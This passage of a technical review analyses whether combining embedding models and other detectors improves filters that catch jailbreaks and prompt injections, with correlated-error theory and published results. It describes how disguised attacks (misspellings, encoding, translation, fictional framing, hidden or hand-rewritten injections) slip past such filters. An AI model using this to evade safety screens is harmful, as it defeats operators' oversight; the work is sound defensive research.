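Both Q and r are 0 when the embedders miss attacks independently and positive when they tend to miss the same ones, but Q is always at least as far from 0 as r. Using a published Q in place of r in the joint-miss formula therefore usually overestimates the overlap.

Raw agreement is even harder to interpret. A and B give the same result on 83.2% of the attacks, but two independent embedders with the same miss rates would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by its maximum possible value. Here the corrected agreement is (0.832 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.6, the same as r.

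High diversity does not guarantee a good ensemble. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers for breast-tumour data and tested whether ten measures of diversity predicted how much a majority vote improved on the team's best member. The strongest rank correlation was 0.38, and they concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value in that experiment. They note that the improvements were small, which makes them hard to predict. In a separate study of two datasets, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only two of ten measures, the double-fault rate and a measure of how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs, correlated reasonably well with majority-vote results.

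One of Kuncheva and Whitaker's constructed examples shows how much an ensemble's accuracy depends on its combination rule. Three classifiers are each right about 18 of 30 objects, and their errors are slightly negatively correlated on average. A majority vote is right about only 17, fewer than any single classifier. But for each object, at least one classifier is right, so if the objects were attacks, a block-if-any rule would catch them all. When two embedders are combined under that rule, the ensemble misses only the attacks that both miss. Its miss rate is therefore the double-fault rate, and the evaluator needs no other measure to predict it.

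Averaging has a limit of its own. Kuncheva and Whitaker quote a formula by Tumer and Ghosh for L equally good classifiers whose estimation errors have correlation δ:

E_ensemble = E · (1 + δ(L − 1)) / L

E is the error that a better classifier could have avoided. With δ = 0.6, averaging two classifiers removes 20% of E, averaging five removes 32%, and no number of classifiers can remove more than 40%. The formula relies on independence assumptions that real classifiers violate, but it explains why adding classifiers soon stops helping.

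### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and a vote decides the output. Its proponents originally hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and experiments with many versions have resumed now that LLMs make each one cheap to write.

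In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and then all 27 ran on a million more. The average program failed about 700 of these. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 tests. They did so in 1,255, and in two tests eight programs failed at once.

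The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but went wrong in borderline cases because of the computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

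Even so, Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how independent work can produce dependent failures. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two separately chosen programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

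E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate unequal difficulty with two coins that each have a 0.4 chance of tails under one condition and 0.6 under another. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

For embedders that resemble each other as much as the programs did, Var(θ) replaces r·p(1 − p) in the joint-miss formula. Blind spots are one source of this variance. Suppose that three quarters of attacks are plain and a quarter are disguised, and that a typical embedder misses 10% of the plain ones and 90% of the disguised ones. Suppose also that the embedders miss independently within each family of attacks.

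| Attacks | One embedder misses | Two both miss | Three all miss | Majority of three misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (75%) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Disguised (25%) | 90% | 81% | 73% | 97% |
| All | 30% | 21% | 18% | 26% |

The embedders' misses have an overall correlation of 0.57, although within either family of attacks, one embedder's miss does not make another's more likely. Most of the improvement from a second embedder is on plain attacks, where one embedder already did well. An ensemble can therefore raise overall recall by nine points while barely improving detection of disguised attacks. A majority vote makes this blind spot worse, because most embedders miss the disguised attacks and outvote the few that catch them. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in their model. In one of their examples, the failure rate of a majority vote was lowest with seven program versions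 and rose when they added more.

Combining models is more promising when they differ by design. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, as described by Littlewood and colleagues, considers two teams that have to use different methods and so have different difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B. The joint failure rate is then the average of θ_A(x)θ_B(x), which can be lower than if the failures were independent. Suppose half the attacks are translated and half are misspelt. Embedder A misses 90% of the translated attacks and 10% of the misspelt ones, and embedder B does the reverse. Each misses 50% overall, so they would both miss 25% of attacks if their failures were independent, but under this model they both miss only 9%.

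### Reasons to expect shared misses

Embedding models can share weaknesses, much like programs written to the same specification. Most of them learn subject matter better than intent, so they are likely to confuse the same attacks with the same harmless questions. None of them receives information about who wrote a text. Models that use the same codebook also have the same gaps in coverage.

Many embedders also start from the same pretrained model. GTE, E5 and Stella, for example, are all built on BERT, an older language model. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that different embedders produced for the same texts. Without any adjustment, a text's GTE vector was almost always closer to its own Stella vector than to any other text's Stella vector in batches of 8,192. E5's vectors matched those of GTE and Stella nearly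 as reliably. Vectors from embedders with different base models matched no better than chance. Embedders with the same base model usually share a tokenizer too, and Tao and colleagues found that embedders with the same tokenizer lost similar amounts of accuracy on corrupted text.

The best evidence on whether models make the same errors comes from LLMs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture on a second leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. If this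 holds for embedders, an operator who combines a leaderboard's top models may get less diversity than expected from models made by different companies.

These percentages do not translate directly into joint misses, because a filter can be wrong about an attack only by letting it through. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is a closer parallel. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Errors explain only part of the difference, because some firms used the same LLM and firms with good rankings should reject the same unsuitable applicants.

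### Reasons to expect different misses

Embedders also differ in ways that affect known blind spots. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) lists training objective, supported languages and maximum input length among the main differences, and found that no embedder led on every kind of task. LaBSE, trained to match translations, was best at finding translated sentence pairs but did badly at search. An English-only embedder and a well-aligned multilingual one should therefore fail on different attacks, as should a model that reads whole words and one that reads single characters, but this needs to be measured. A multilingual embedder that is weaker in English may help with Russian attacks but use up part of the false-positive budget for everything else.

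An embedder that accepts longer inputs can catch requests that another embedder never reads. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used three embedders to measure how much language models' answers differed. MiniLM read only the first 256 tokens of each answer, while text-embedding-3-small could read 8,191 and Qwen3-Embedding 32,000. A request that an attacker places after the 256th token cannot affect MiniLM's vector, but it can still affect the other two. The operator could get the same benefit from MiniLM alone by splitting long prompts into segments, though this would produce more scores per prompt.

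In the same study, the three embedders ranked 703 pairs of language models in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. Averages over thousands of answers can agree closely even when one embedder does not process the end of a long text.

### Similar geometry and identical errors

Some researchers argue that neural networks converge on one representation of the world as they grow, which is called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If this were fully true, combining large embedders would eventually be pointless. Jha and colleagues found support for a version of the hypothesis by training a translator between embedding spaces without giving it both models' embeddings of any text. For most pairs of embedders, more than 90% of the translated vectors had the right text as their nearest match.

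A translator from GTR to E5 embeddings, trained on ordinary search queries and Wikipedia passages, found the right text 84% of the time on similar material but 1% of the time on medical records. The translator may have failed to generalise, or the two models may arrange medical records differently. Disguised attacks are also far from ordinary text, so agreement between the models on Wikipedia is weak evidence that they agree on such attacks.

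Gröger and colleagues found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measure it, because larger networks score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, the similarity in overall structure largely disappeared. The representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between relations and distances.

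For a codebook screen, agreement between models about neighbours is more worrying than agreement about distances. If one model places a disguised attack among harmless texts, another may well do the same. Disagreement about distances could still lead to different decisions, because the filter blocks by distance. Both inferences are conjecture, because these studies did not test attacks.

Similarity between the vectors themselves says little either way. Suppose that embedder B produces exactly A's vectors, all turned by the same rotation R. A text's two vectors may then be at right angles, but

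(Ru) · (Rv) = u · v

for every pair of texts, so both embedders give identical scores and miss identical attacks. This is why researchers compare relations within each space. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) for the overall pattern of similarities and the overlap of nearest neighbours for local detail.

Two embedders can be similar by CKA and still retrieve different passages. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2024) compared 19 embedders on five search collections. CKA was high for most pairs, but when two embedders each retrieved ten passages for a query, the overlap was mostly below 0.5. Overlap is the number of passages in both lists divided by the number in either, so 0.5 corresponds to six or seven shared passages out of ten. Three models, bge-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large, were almost identical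 by CKA and had the highest overlaps. They come from different developers, but an operator who combined them for variety would probably gain little.

Two embedders with low overlap in the neighbours they retrieve may still miss the same attacks. A codebook screen needs only one stored attack above the threshold, so two embedders can find entirely different neighbours and both block the prompt. They can also retrieve different harmless texts and both let it through. Similarity studies can help an operator rule out near-duplicates such as bge-large and UAE-Large, but the operator can identify a useful second model only by counting the real attacks that both models miss, for each attack family and at a fixed total false-positive rate.

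## What experiments show about combining embedding models

No published study appears to have combined several sentence embedders to detect jailbreaks or prompt injections and compared the combination with the best single embedder at the same false-positive rate. Ayub and Majumdar tested three embedders, Galinkin and Sablotny four, and Alanova and colleagues three, but each team ran them one at a time. Their results still put limits on what some combinations could have achieved. In a few related experiments, researchers combined other kinds of detector.

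### Bounds from published recall

Published recall sets limits on what a block-if-any rule could catch. If embedder i on its own catches a share Rᵢ of attacks, the recall of the combination lies between two values:

max Rᵢ ≤ R_any ≤ min(1, R₁ + R₂ + R₃)

It reaches the upper limit only if no two embedders catch the same attack. Alanova and colleagues' English results at 1% FPR give these limits:

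| Dataset | BGE-M3 | E5 | Jina | Any flag, lowest | Any flag, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 24.4% | 12.4% | 25.6% | 62.4% |
| Safe-Guard | 91.9% | 95.2% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% | 57.0% |
| Aegis | 3.3% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 11.0% |

The FPR of the combination would be between 1% and 3%.

On Aegis, the combination's recall would be at most 11.0%, or 12.8% if BGE-M3's recall is 5.1%, as listed in Alanova and colleagues' detailed results, rather than 3.3%. But BGE-M3 alone would also catch more at an FPR of 3%. A straight line between its published results at about 1% and 29% FPR gives a recall of about 8%. At best, then, the combination would gain only three to five points over BGE-M3 alone at the same FPR.

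The range for prompt-injection-safety is too wide to show whether combining the three embedders helps. If they missed attacks independently, they would catch 51% together, but shared weaknesses would lower that figure. The same interpolation puts BGE-M3 alone at about 30% with a 3% budget, so a combination near the lower limit could catch fewer attacks than BGE-M3. An evaluator would need to know which embedders caught which prompts to settle this, but the published tables give only totals.

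The limits apply only to the block-if-any rule at those thresholds. Averaging the scores could catch an attack that falls just short of all three thresholds. A classifier trained on the joined vectors could catch more, because it can use relations between embedders. For example, two embedders might give each harmless prompt nearly the same rank, while a disguised attack ranks as slightly suspicious on one and ordinary on the other. Neither embedder would flag the attack at 1% FPR, but a classifier could learn to flag the difference in rank. A fair test would compare this classifier with one trained on the best single embedder's vectors, since any gain might come from the training alone.

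### Five detectors for web agents

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to combining embedding models. They collected 991 texts from injection attacks on web agents, which are LLM programs that browse websites for a user, and 2,707 harmless texts of similar kinds. They then ran five detectors on these texts and combined the detectors' decisions.

PromptArmor uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains a malicious instruction. Known-answer detection prompts an LLM to repeat a secret word and ignore the text, and flags the text if the reply omits the word. DataSentinel uses an LLM fine-tuned for that test. PromptGuard is a small classifier from Meta. The remaining detector is a logistic regression on all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

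| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 274 (27.7%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| DataSentinel | 180 (18.2%) | 29 (1.1%) |
| PromptGuard | 92 (9.3%) | 11 (0.4%) |
| Known-answer detection | 0 | 3 (0.1%) |
| MiniLM classifier | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the five | 305 (30.8%) | 46 (1.7%) |
| Majority of the five | 58 (5.9%) | 0 |

Blocking a text when any detector flagged it caught 31 more attacks than PromptArmor alone, but also flagged 43 more harmless texts. The detectors' individual false positives add up to 46, the same as the combined rule's total, so no two detectors flagged the same harmless text. Their catches overlapped heavily, with 546 catches covering only 305 different attacks. A block-if-any rule needs detectors that catch different attacks but flag the same harmless texts.

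Most of the gain came from one pair, PromptArmor and PromptGuard, which together would catch 297 attacks and flag 14 harmless texts. Adding DataSentinel would catch eight more attacks but flag 29 more harmless texts, and known-answer detection would add only false positives. An operator should therefore test each detector separately before adding it.

The majority vote did badly because two of the five detectors caught nothing, so the vote blocked an attack only when the other three all flagged it. These results don't allow a comparison at equal false positive rates, because PromptArmor outputs only yes or no and has no threshold that could be lowered until it also flags 1.7% of harmless texts.

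The MiniLM classifier failed at least partly because its training data didn't cover the attacks it missed. Liu and colleagues had trained it on 1,000 texts from general prompt-injection data. When they trained it instead on half of the malicious forum posts and issue reports in their collection, it caught 90% of the remaining half but none of the other attack types. A second embedder with the same training examples might well have missed the same attacks.

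### Selecting a scorer and combining several

Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, used several embedders in one system. Their method learns what harmless prompts look like and flags prompts that differ, so it needs no labelled attacks. They ran isolation forests on each of the three sets of embeddings that Ayub and Majumdar had published. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that it can separate from the rest in a few splits. They used four forest sizes for each embedder, which made twelve scorers.

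Researchers tested a method for combining scorers in 1,000 trials, each with 2,000 harmless reference prompts and 100 new prompts, 20 of them malicious. The method estimated how many new prompts each scorer would flag, kept the three scorers with the highest estimates, and averaged their scores, giving more weight to those with higher estimates. The combination found about as many attacks as the best single scorer, which the researchers could identify only afterwards, and generally more than the worst.

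The blend is more useful for choosing a good scorer than for combining embedders. Operators who combine models hope to beat the best single model, rather than just match it as they would by selecting one, by using several scores for the same prompt. Here the three leading scorers could all have used the same embedder. Averaging three forests built on the same vectors reduces random variation between forests, but it cannot restore information the embedder lost.

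The selector also chooses scorers based on the whole batch of prompts and hardly at all on each individual prompt. It therefore cannot send a Russian prompt to a multilingual embedder and a misspelt one to an embedder that handles typos well. A selector that could do this reliably would catch attacks that any single embedder misses.

Lee, Popov and Ren limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged prompts that are harmless. This rate depends on how common attacks are. In their trials, a filter that caught half the attacks with a false discovery rate of 10% would have a false positive rate (FPR) of about 1.4%. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, catching half the attacks at the same false discovery rate would require an FPR of about 0.006%. Their results therefore do not directly show recall at 1% FPR.

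### Members with different training data

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL, an ensemble of nine copies of Meta's 86-million-parameter classifier Prompt Guard 2, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. For each prompt, BAGEL picks some of the copies at random, shifts each copy's score so that its threshold lies at 0.5, and averages the results. On five datasets that none of the copies had trained on, F1 rose from 0.710 with one copy to 0.757 with five and 0.764 with all nine.

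All nine members have the same architecture, tokenizer and initial training. The experiment therefore tests whether fine-tuning the members on different data helps, and it provides little evidence about combining embedders that differ in other ways. If the tokenizer breaks a disguised word into meaningless pieces, all nine members receive the same pieces.

Hassan and colleagues also achieved part of the gain by training a small model to pick the most suitable member for each prompt. This reached an F1 of 0.747, about two thirds of the way from the score of one random member to that of all nine. Their main comparison does not include a single Prompt Guard model fine-tuned on all nine datasets, which would need a ninth of the full ensemble's compute to run. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from having nine models rather than nine datasets.

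The false-positive rates are also too high for most services. With five members, BAGEL caught 65.8% of malicious prompts and blocked 30.7% of harmless ones. ShieldGemma, a larger classifier from Google, caught 56.9% and blocked 6.8%. BAGEL had the higher F1, but about four fifths of the test prompts were malicious, which favoured detectors that flag a lot. Hassan and colleagues point out that flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.886.

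Adding random blocking to ShieldGemma allows a comparison with BAGEL on similar terms. If an operator used ShieldGemma and also blocked a random quarter of the prompts it let through, the combination would catch 67.7% of malicious prompts and block 30.1% of harmless ones, slightly better than the five-member BAGEL on both measures. The best version of BAGEL, with three members including the selected one, caught 67.5% and blocked 28.8%, only marginally better than ShieldGemma with random blocking.

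BAGEL gives clearer evidence about how to add a specialist for a known blind spot. Hassan and colleagues fine-tuned a tenth ensemble member on WildJailbreak, a dataset unlike the others, and tested the ensemble on separate prompts from the same dataset. F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.92 when the selector used one member per prompt. The gain shrank as BAGEL averaged more members, because the specialist's score counted for less.

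### Hybrid classifiers on one encoder

*JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) calls two of its designs hybrids, but each uses only one encoder. Both pass the output vector of a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent encoder in the BERT family, to a set of decision trees. One design uses a random forest and the other uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. If the encoder gives an attack and a harmless question the same vector, each tree produces the same output for both.

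On this encoder, the forest often did no better than a single linear layer. On Galinkin and Sablotny's prompts, the linear layer missed 21% of attacks and blocked 3.4% of harmless prompts, while the forest missed 61% and blocked 6.7%. On BIPIA, a small set of indirect injections, the forest missed slightly fewer attacks (21% versus 22%) but blocked 17% of harmless prompts, while the linear layer blocked none.

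Datta and Rajasekar also tested three encoders separately, and these results are more relevant to ensembles. With a linear layer on ToxicChat, the ModernBERT version missed 25.0% of attacks, while the EuroBERT version missed 5.4% and also had a lower false positive rate. The ranking reversed on JavelinBench, their own collection of difficult prompts, where the EuroBERT version blocked 90% of harmless prompts and the ModernBERT version blocked 9%.

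Encoders can therefore differ greatly in where they fail, and an ensemble is useful only if its members fail on different inputs. But a pair that blocks every prompt flagged by either model has a false positive rate at least as high as that of the model with more false positives, so this pair would block 90% or more of the harmless prompts in JavelinBench. An operator would have to recalibrate the EuroBERT version first, which might remove its advantage on ToxicChat.

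### Evidence from related tasks

Combining much stronger detectors has also brought modest gains. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested five LLM judges on 159 attacks and 770 harmless prompts, the latter mostly from Singapore's public-service chatbots. Each judge gave each prompt one of six scores, and the researchers fitted a weight for each judge and a common threshold.

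The best single judge, GPT-5.1, had an F1 of 0.880. The best pair reached 0.896 and the best group of three reached 0.901. Only four of the ten pairs beat their better member, and all five groups of four did worse than the best three judges within them. The gain from 0.880 to 0.901 amounts to about six fewer errors on this test set, and it may be partly luck, because 0.901 was the best result among 25 combinations.

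Le and colleagues attribute the losses in larger groups to conflicting signals, but overfitting is another likely cause. On the prompts used to fit it, a weighted average can at least match its best member by giving the others zero weight. They fitted the weights on about 127 attacks at a time and tested on the rest, so chance patterns could easily have influenced the weights. An operator who trains a combiner on embedders' scores also risks overfitting.

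Detectors can also miss the same attack for different reasons. *Confidently Wrong* tested three prompt-injection classifiers on harmless-sounding instructions hidden in longer documents. All three gave these injections average scores of 0.07 or less, where 1 means certainly malicious. The surrounding document hid the instruction from ProtectAI's classifier, while Meta's two classifiers mostly responded to harmful wording, which the instruction lacked. Despite these differences, the classifiers did not complement each other on this family of attacks.

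The evidence on embedders of different sizes is similar. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tested whether four encoders, from MiniLM to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, could distinguish safe from unsafe chatbot answers. On the dataset BeaverTails, the prompts alone gave scores of 0.68 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. When the study removed this clue by using only prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers, the four encoders scored between 0.59 and 0.62 with the answers as input. A combination could still help if the encoders made different mistakes, but none of them had much information to contribute.

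Running one model on different versions of an input may give more varied results than running different models on the same input. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test in which one model was used to detect injections in several representations of a web page. The best single representation gave a recall of 73.7%, and flagging a page when any representation was flagged raised this to 87.7%. Part of that gain would disappear at a fixed false-positive rate, and the same would be true for an embedding filter that scores a prompt together with its decoded or translated version.

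These tasks don't settle whether combining sentence embedders reduces their blind spots. LLM judges can reason about a request's purpose, and the injection classifiers in *Confidently Wrong* were trained on labelled attacks, whereas a codebook screen only measures similarity. The results do make it less likely that simply adding embedders would bring large gains, because even detectors that differed more from one another often failed on the same inputs.

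### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with several hundred working attacks. The evaluator would build matched families of attacks by making misspelt, encoded, translated, fictional and professionally framed versions of each, then confirm that the target LLM still follows them. The translations should include less documented languages such as Tamil. The families need to be separate because *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* found that the best detector changed from one test set to another. The evaluator would also apply the same changes to harmless prompts on the same subjects.

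The embedders should differ in ways that matter for these families. A reasonable set would include a small English model, a multilingual model trained on translations, a model built from an LLM, and a model that reads characters or word fragments. The last could need very little compute. For one kind of injection against LLM agents, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, beat sentence embedders that need more compute.

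Each combination would then compete with several alternatives, all with a total FPR of 1%:

| Alternative | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Best single embedder, chosen on other data | Whether adding models beats choosing one well |
| One larger embedder with the same running cost | Whether the gain comes from variety or from extra computing power |
| Best single embedder with decoding, spelling correction and sentence-level scoring | Whether cheaper repairs recover the same attacks |
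| Two nearly identical embedders, such as bge-large and UAE-Large | Whether the test reports a gain where almost none should exist |

To compare them at equal compute, the evaluator could test an ensemble of three embedders with 110 million parameters each against a single embedder with 330 million. Parameter counts only roughly indicate compute, so the evaluator should also measure the time per prompt. If the ensemble uses a trained classifier, each single embedder should have one too, trained on the same prompts.

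With 10,000 harmless prompts for setting the thresholds and another 10,000 for measuring the false-positive rate (FPR), about 100 prompts in each group score above a threshold set for a 1% FPR. The standard error of the measured FPR is then 0.1 percentage points.

The number of attacks per family matters just as much. Suppose only the ensemble catches 10% of a family's attacks, and only the larger embedder catches another 5%, so the ensemble's gain is five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 1 to 9 points with 300 independent attacks, and from about 3 to 7 with 1,000.

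The evaluator should publish every embedder's score for every prompt, so that other researchers can count joint misses and try other combination rules without repeating the experiment. An ensemble would be worth the extra computation if it beat both the larger embedder and the repaired single embedder on the disguised families.

A rough first test of combining models would need little new work. Ayub and Majumdar's published embeddings cover the same prompts with three models, so a researcher could join each prompt's three vectors into a single vector of 2,944 numbers, then compare a classifier trained on the joined vectors with classifiers trained on each model's vectors alone. The data have no labels for disguises, and the researcher would have to keep near-copies on the same side of the train-test split. Alanova and colleagues' datasets and embedders are also public, so a rerun that saves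 individual scores could replace the range of 25.6% to 62.4% with a single figure.

An ensemble that catches a fixed set of attacks might still fail against attackers who adapt. Jaiswal and colleagues note that attackers can write prompts to minimise similarity to known attacks. An ensemble helps against such prompts only if text chosen to mislead one embedder fails to mislead the others. The evaluator should therefore add a family of attacks written by people who know how the filter works. In a test of this kind, Liu and colleagues rewrote one set of injections by hand to remove explicit instructions, and PromptArmor's recall fell from 70% to 36%.

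## Representations other than a sentence embedding

A second embedder still reduces each prompt to one vector that mostly reflects its topic. An operator could instead add a different kind of signal, such as counts of words or letters, separate vectors for each token, activations from inside a language model, or a written description of what the prompt is trying to do. These signals are more likely than a second embedder to fail on different attacks from the first embedder, but some take far longer to compute.

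### Word and character counts

Term frequency–inverse document frequency (TF-IDF) represents a text by its words alone. Each word in the vocabulary has an entry, which for a word t in a text x is

tfidf(t, x) = n(t, x) · log(N / Nₜ)

Here n(t, x) is the number of times t occurs in x, N is the number of texts in the training collection, and Nₜ is the number that contain t. Words that occur in nearly every text get almost no weight, and rare words get a lot. A classifier then learns which words indicate an attack. The method needs no neural network, so it adds almost no time, and it recognises stock phrases well. But like a keyword rule, it can miss a paraphrase whose wording never occurred in the training attacks.

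Counting short runs of letters, called character n-grams, makes the method less sensitive to odd spelling. "Instructions" contains ten three-letter runs, from "ins" to "ons". One wrong letter in the middle of the word changes three of them and leaves seven, so the misspelt word still resembles the original. If every vowel changes, only "nst" and "str" remain.

Classifiers trained on word counts usually catch less than those trained on embeddings. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, logistic regression on TF-IDF caught 28% of attacks from the training sources and 11% of harmful requests from HarmBench at a 1% false-positive rate. The same method on bge-small embeddings caught 51% and 19%. But TF-IDF had the best balance of errors of any detector on a set that mixed injections with harmless prompts in attack-like wording, probably because the injections in that set share many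 of the same words.

A classifier based on word counts can easily flag harmless discussions of security. Shire and Kim found that words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden" weighed heavily in their TF-IDF classifier. Terms for overriding instructions occurred in 23% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections, and terms for system prompts, tools or context in 39%. The classifier assigned a 0.85 probability of injection to a request for help writing a hijack-resistant system prompt. Embedding models often flag the same kind of prompt, so adding a word-count classifier to one may cause few extra false positives.

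*MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) takes a weighted average of the outputs of a neural detector and a TF-IDF classifier based on character counts. The neural detector is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, fine-tuned to find English and Bangla injections hidden in emails, tables and other documents.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best character-count classifier | 64.9% | 9.8% | 0.842 |
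| Fine-tuned Qwen | 97.9% | 52.9% | 0.907 |
| Qwen and character counts | 89.2% | 11.4% | 0.935 |

The false-positive rates were calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply a test set of 2,000 attacks and 800 harmless texts. At the chosen thresholds, the combination missed more attacks than Qwen alone but had a much lower false-positive rate. Its higher AUC suggests that it might also catch more attacks at an equal false-positive rate, but the published results do not include recall at a 1% rate. The attacks were synthetic, and Muhtadi and Tazwar suspect that the templates left traces in the wording, which would make a character count work better on them than on real attacks.

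### Sparse and per-token outputs

BGE-M3 can produce two other outputs in the same run as its sentence embedding. One, the sparse output, gives each token a learned weight. To compare two texts, the filter multiplies the weights of each token they share and adds up the products. This works much like TF-IDF, except that a token's weight depends on its context. Two texts with no tokens in common score zero, even if their meanings are close.

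The per-token output skips pooling and keeps one vector for each token. If a stored attack c has m tokens, its score against a prompt x is

s(c, x) = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢ · xⱼ

For each token of the stored attack, the filter finds the most similar token in the prompt, then averages these similarities. A request inside a long story can therefore score nearly as high as it would alone, because the story's tokens do not enter the average. However, the encoder mixes some of the story into the request's token vectors, so the story still weakens the match somewhat.

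A long harmless prompt has more tokens that could match a stored attack, so its score tends to rise with length. Comparing tokens also takes far more computation. For a 1,000-token prompt and a codebook of 13,811 attacks with 50 tokens each, the filter needs about 690 million dot products, compared with 13,811 for sentence embeddings. The filter could first use sentence embeddings to pick a shortlist, but it would then miss any framed attack whose stored original was not on the shortlist.

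These expected strengths and weaknesses follow from how the scores work, not from tests on attacks. An operator who already runs BGE-M3 can test them with little extra computation, since one run of the model gives all three outputs.

### Attention to the system prompt

Some detectors record how a language model reacts to a prompt. When the model produces a token, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token influences the result. Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, put a short safety instruction before each user prompt and had Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 generate one token. They recorded how much weight each head in the last layer gave to each token of the instruction. With 20 tokens and 32 heads, this gives 640 numbers, which they passed to a random forest. They expected a jailbreak to change how the model attends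 to its instructions, even when the prompt's subject looks harmless.

They trained the forest on 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 synthetic harmless prompts. For comparison, they trained random forests on TF-IDF, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and OpenAI ada-2 representations of the same prompts. The tests used 269 known jailbreaks collected online, 577 new variants written by a group of LLM agents, and 2,000 harmless questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each detector had to keep its precision above 99%. The recall figures below are approximate because they were calculated from the published F1 scores.

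| Detector | Recall on known jailbreaks | Recall on new jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 11% | 26% |
| MiniLM embeddings | 61% | 59% |
| ada-2 embeddings | 74% | 50% |
| Attention in Phi-2 | 76% | 76% |
| Attention in Phi-3.5-mini | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-4 as judge, without safety training | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-4 as judge, with safety training | 98% | 95% |

The precision limit was stricter than a 1% false-positive rate, because a detector that caught 76% of the new jailbreaks could wrongly flag at most four of the 2,000 harmless questions, or 0.2%. Siska and Sankaran emphasise the comparison between attention and ada-2, but MiniLM did better than ada-2 on the new jailbreaks. Attention caught about 17 percentage points more of them than MiniLM.

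Part of that gain may come from tuning. Siska and Sankaran tried 15 versions of the safety instruction and appear to have chosen the best one using the same new jailbreaks they report results on. The embedding classifiers had no comparable advantage. Siska and Sankaran also used random forests for the embeddings because forests worked best for attention, though another classifier might have suited the embeddings better.

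Most factual questions look nothing like a jailbreak, so testing on them gives little information about false positives on role-play or security questions. Some of the jailbreaks in the test data may also be harmless. One printed in the paper is a request to a programmer for tips on web scraping and handling website logins.

The method's performance depends heavily on which model supplies the attention weights. With Phi-3.5-mini, which has had safety training, it caught fewer jailbreaks than MiniLM did. Siska and Sankaran suggest that fine-tuned models may be poor sources of this signal. Phi-2 is more than a hundred times the size of MiniLM. The operator also has to regenerate the training data whenever the safety instruction changes.

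The experiment compared attention with embeddings but did not combine them, so it does not show whether attention catches the jailbreaks that embeddings miss. A filter that blocks a prompt when either Phi-2 attention or MiniLM flags it would catch at least 76% of the new jailbreaks and could catch all of them.

### Hidden states

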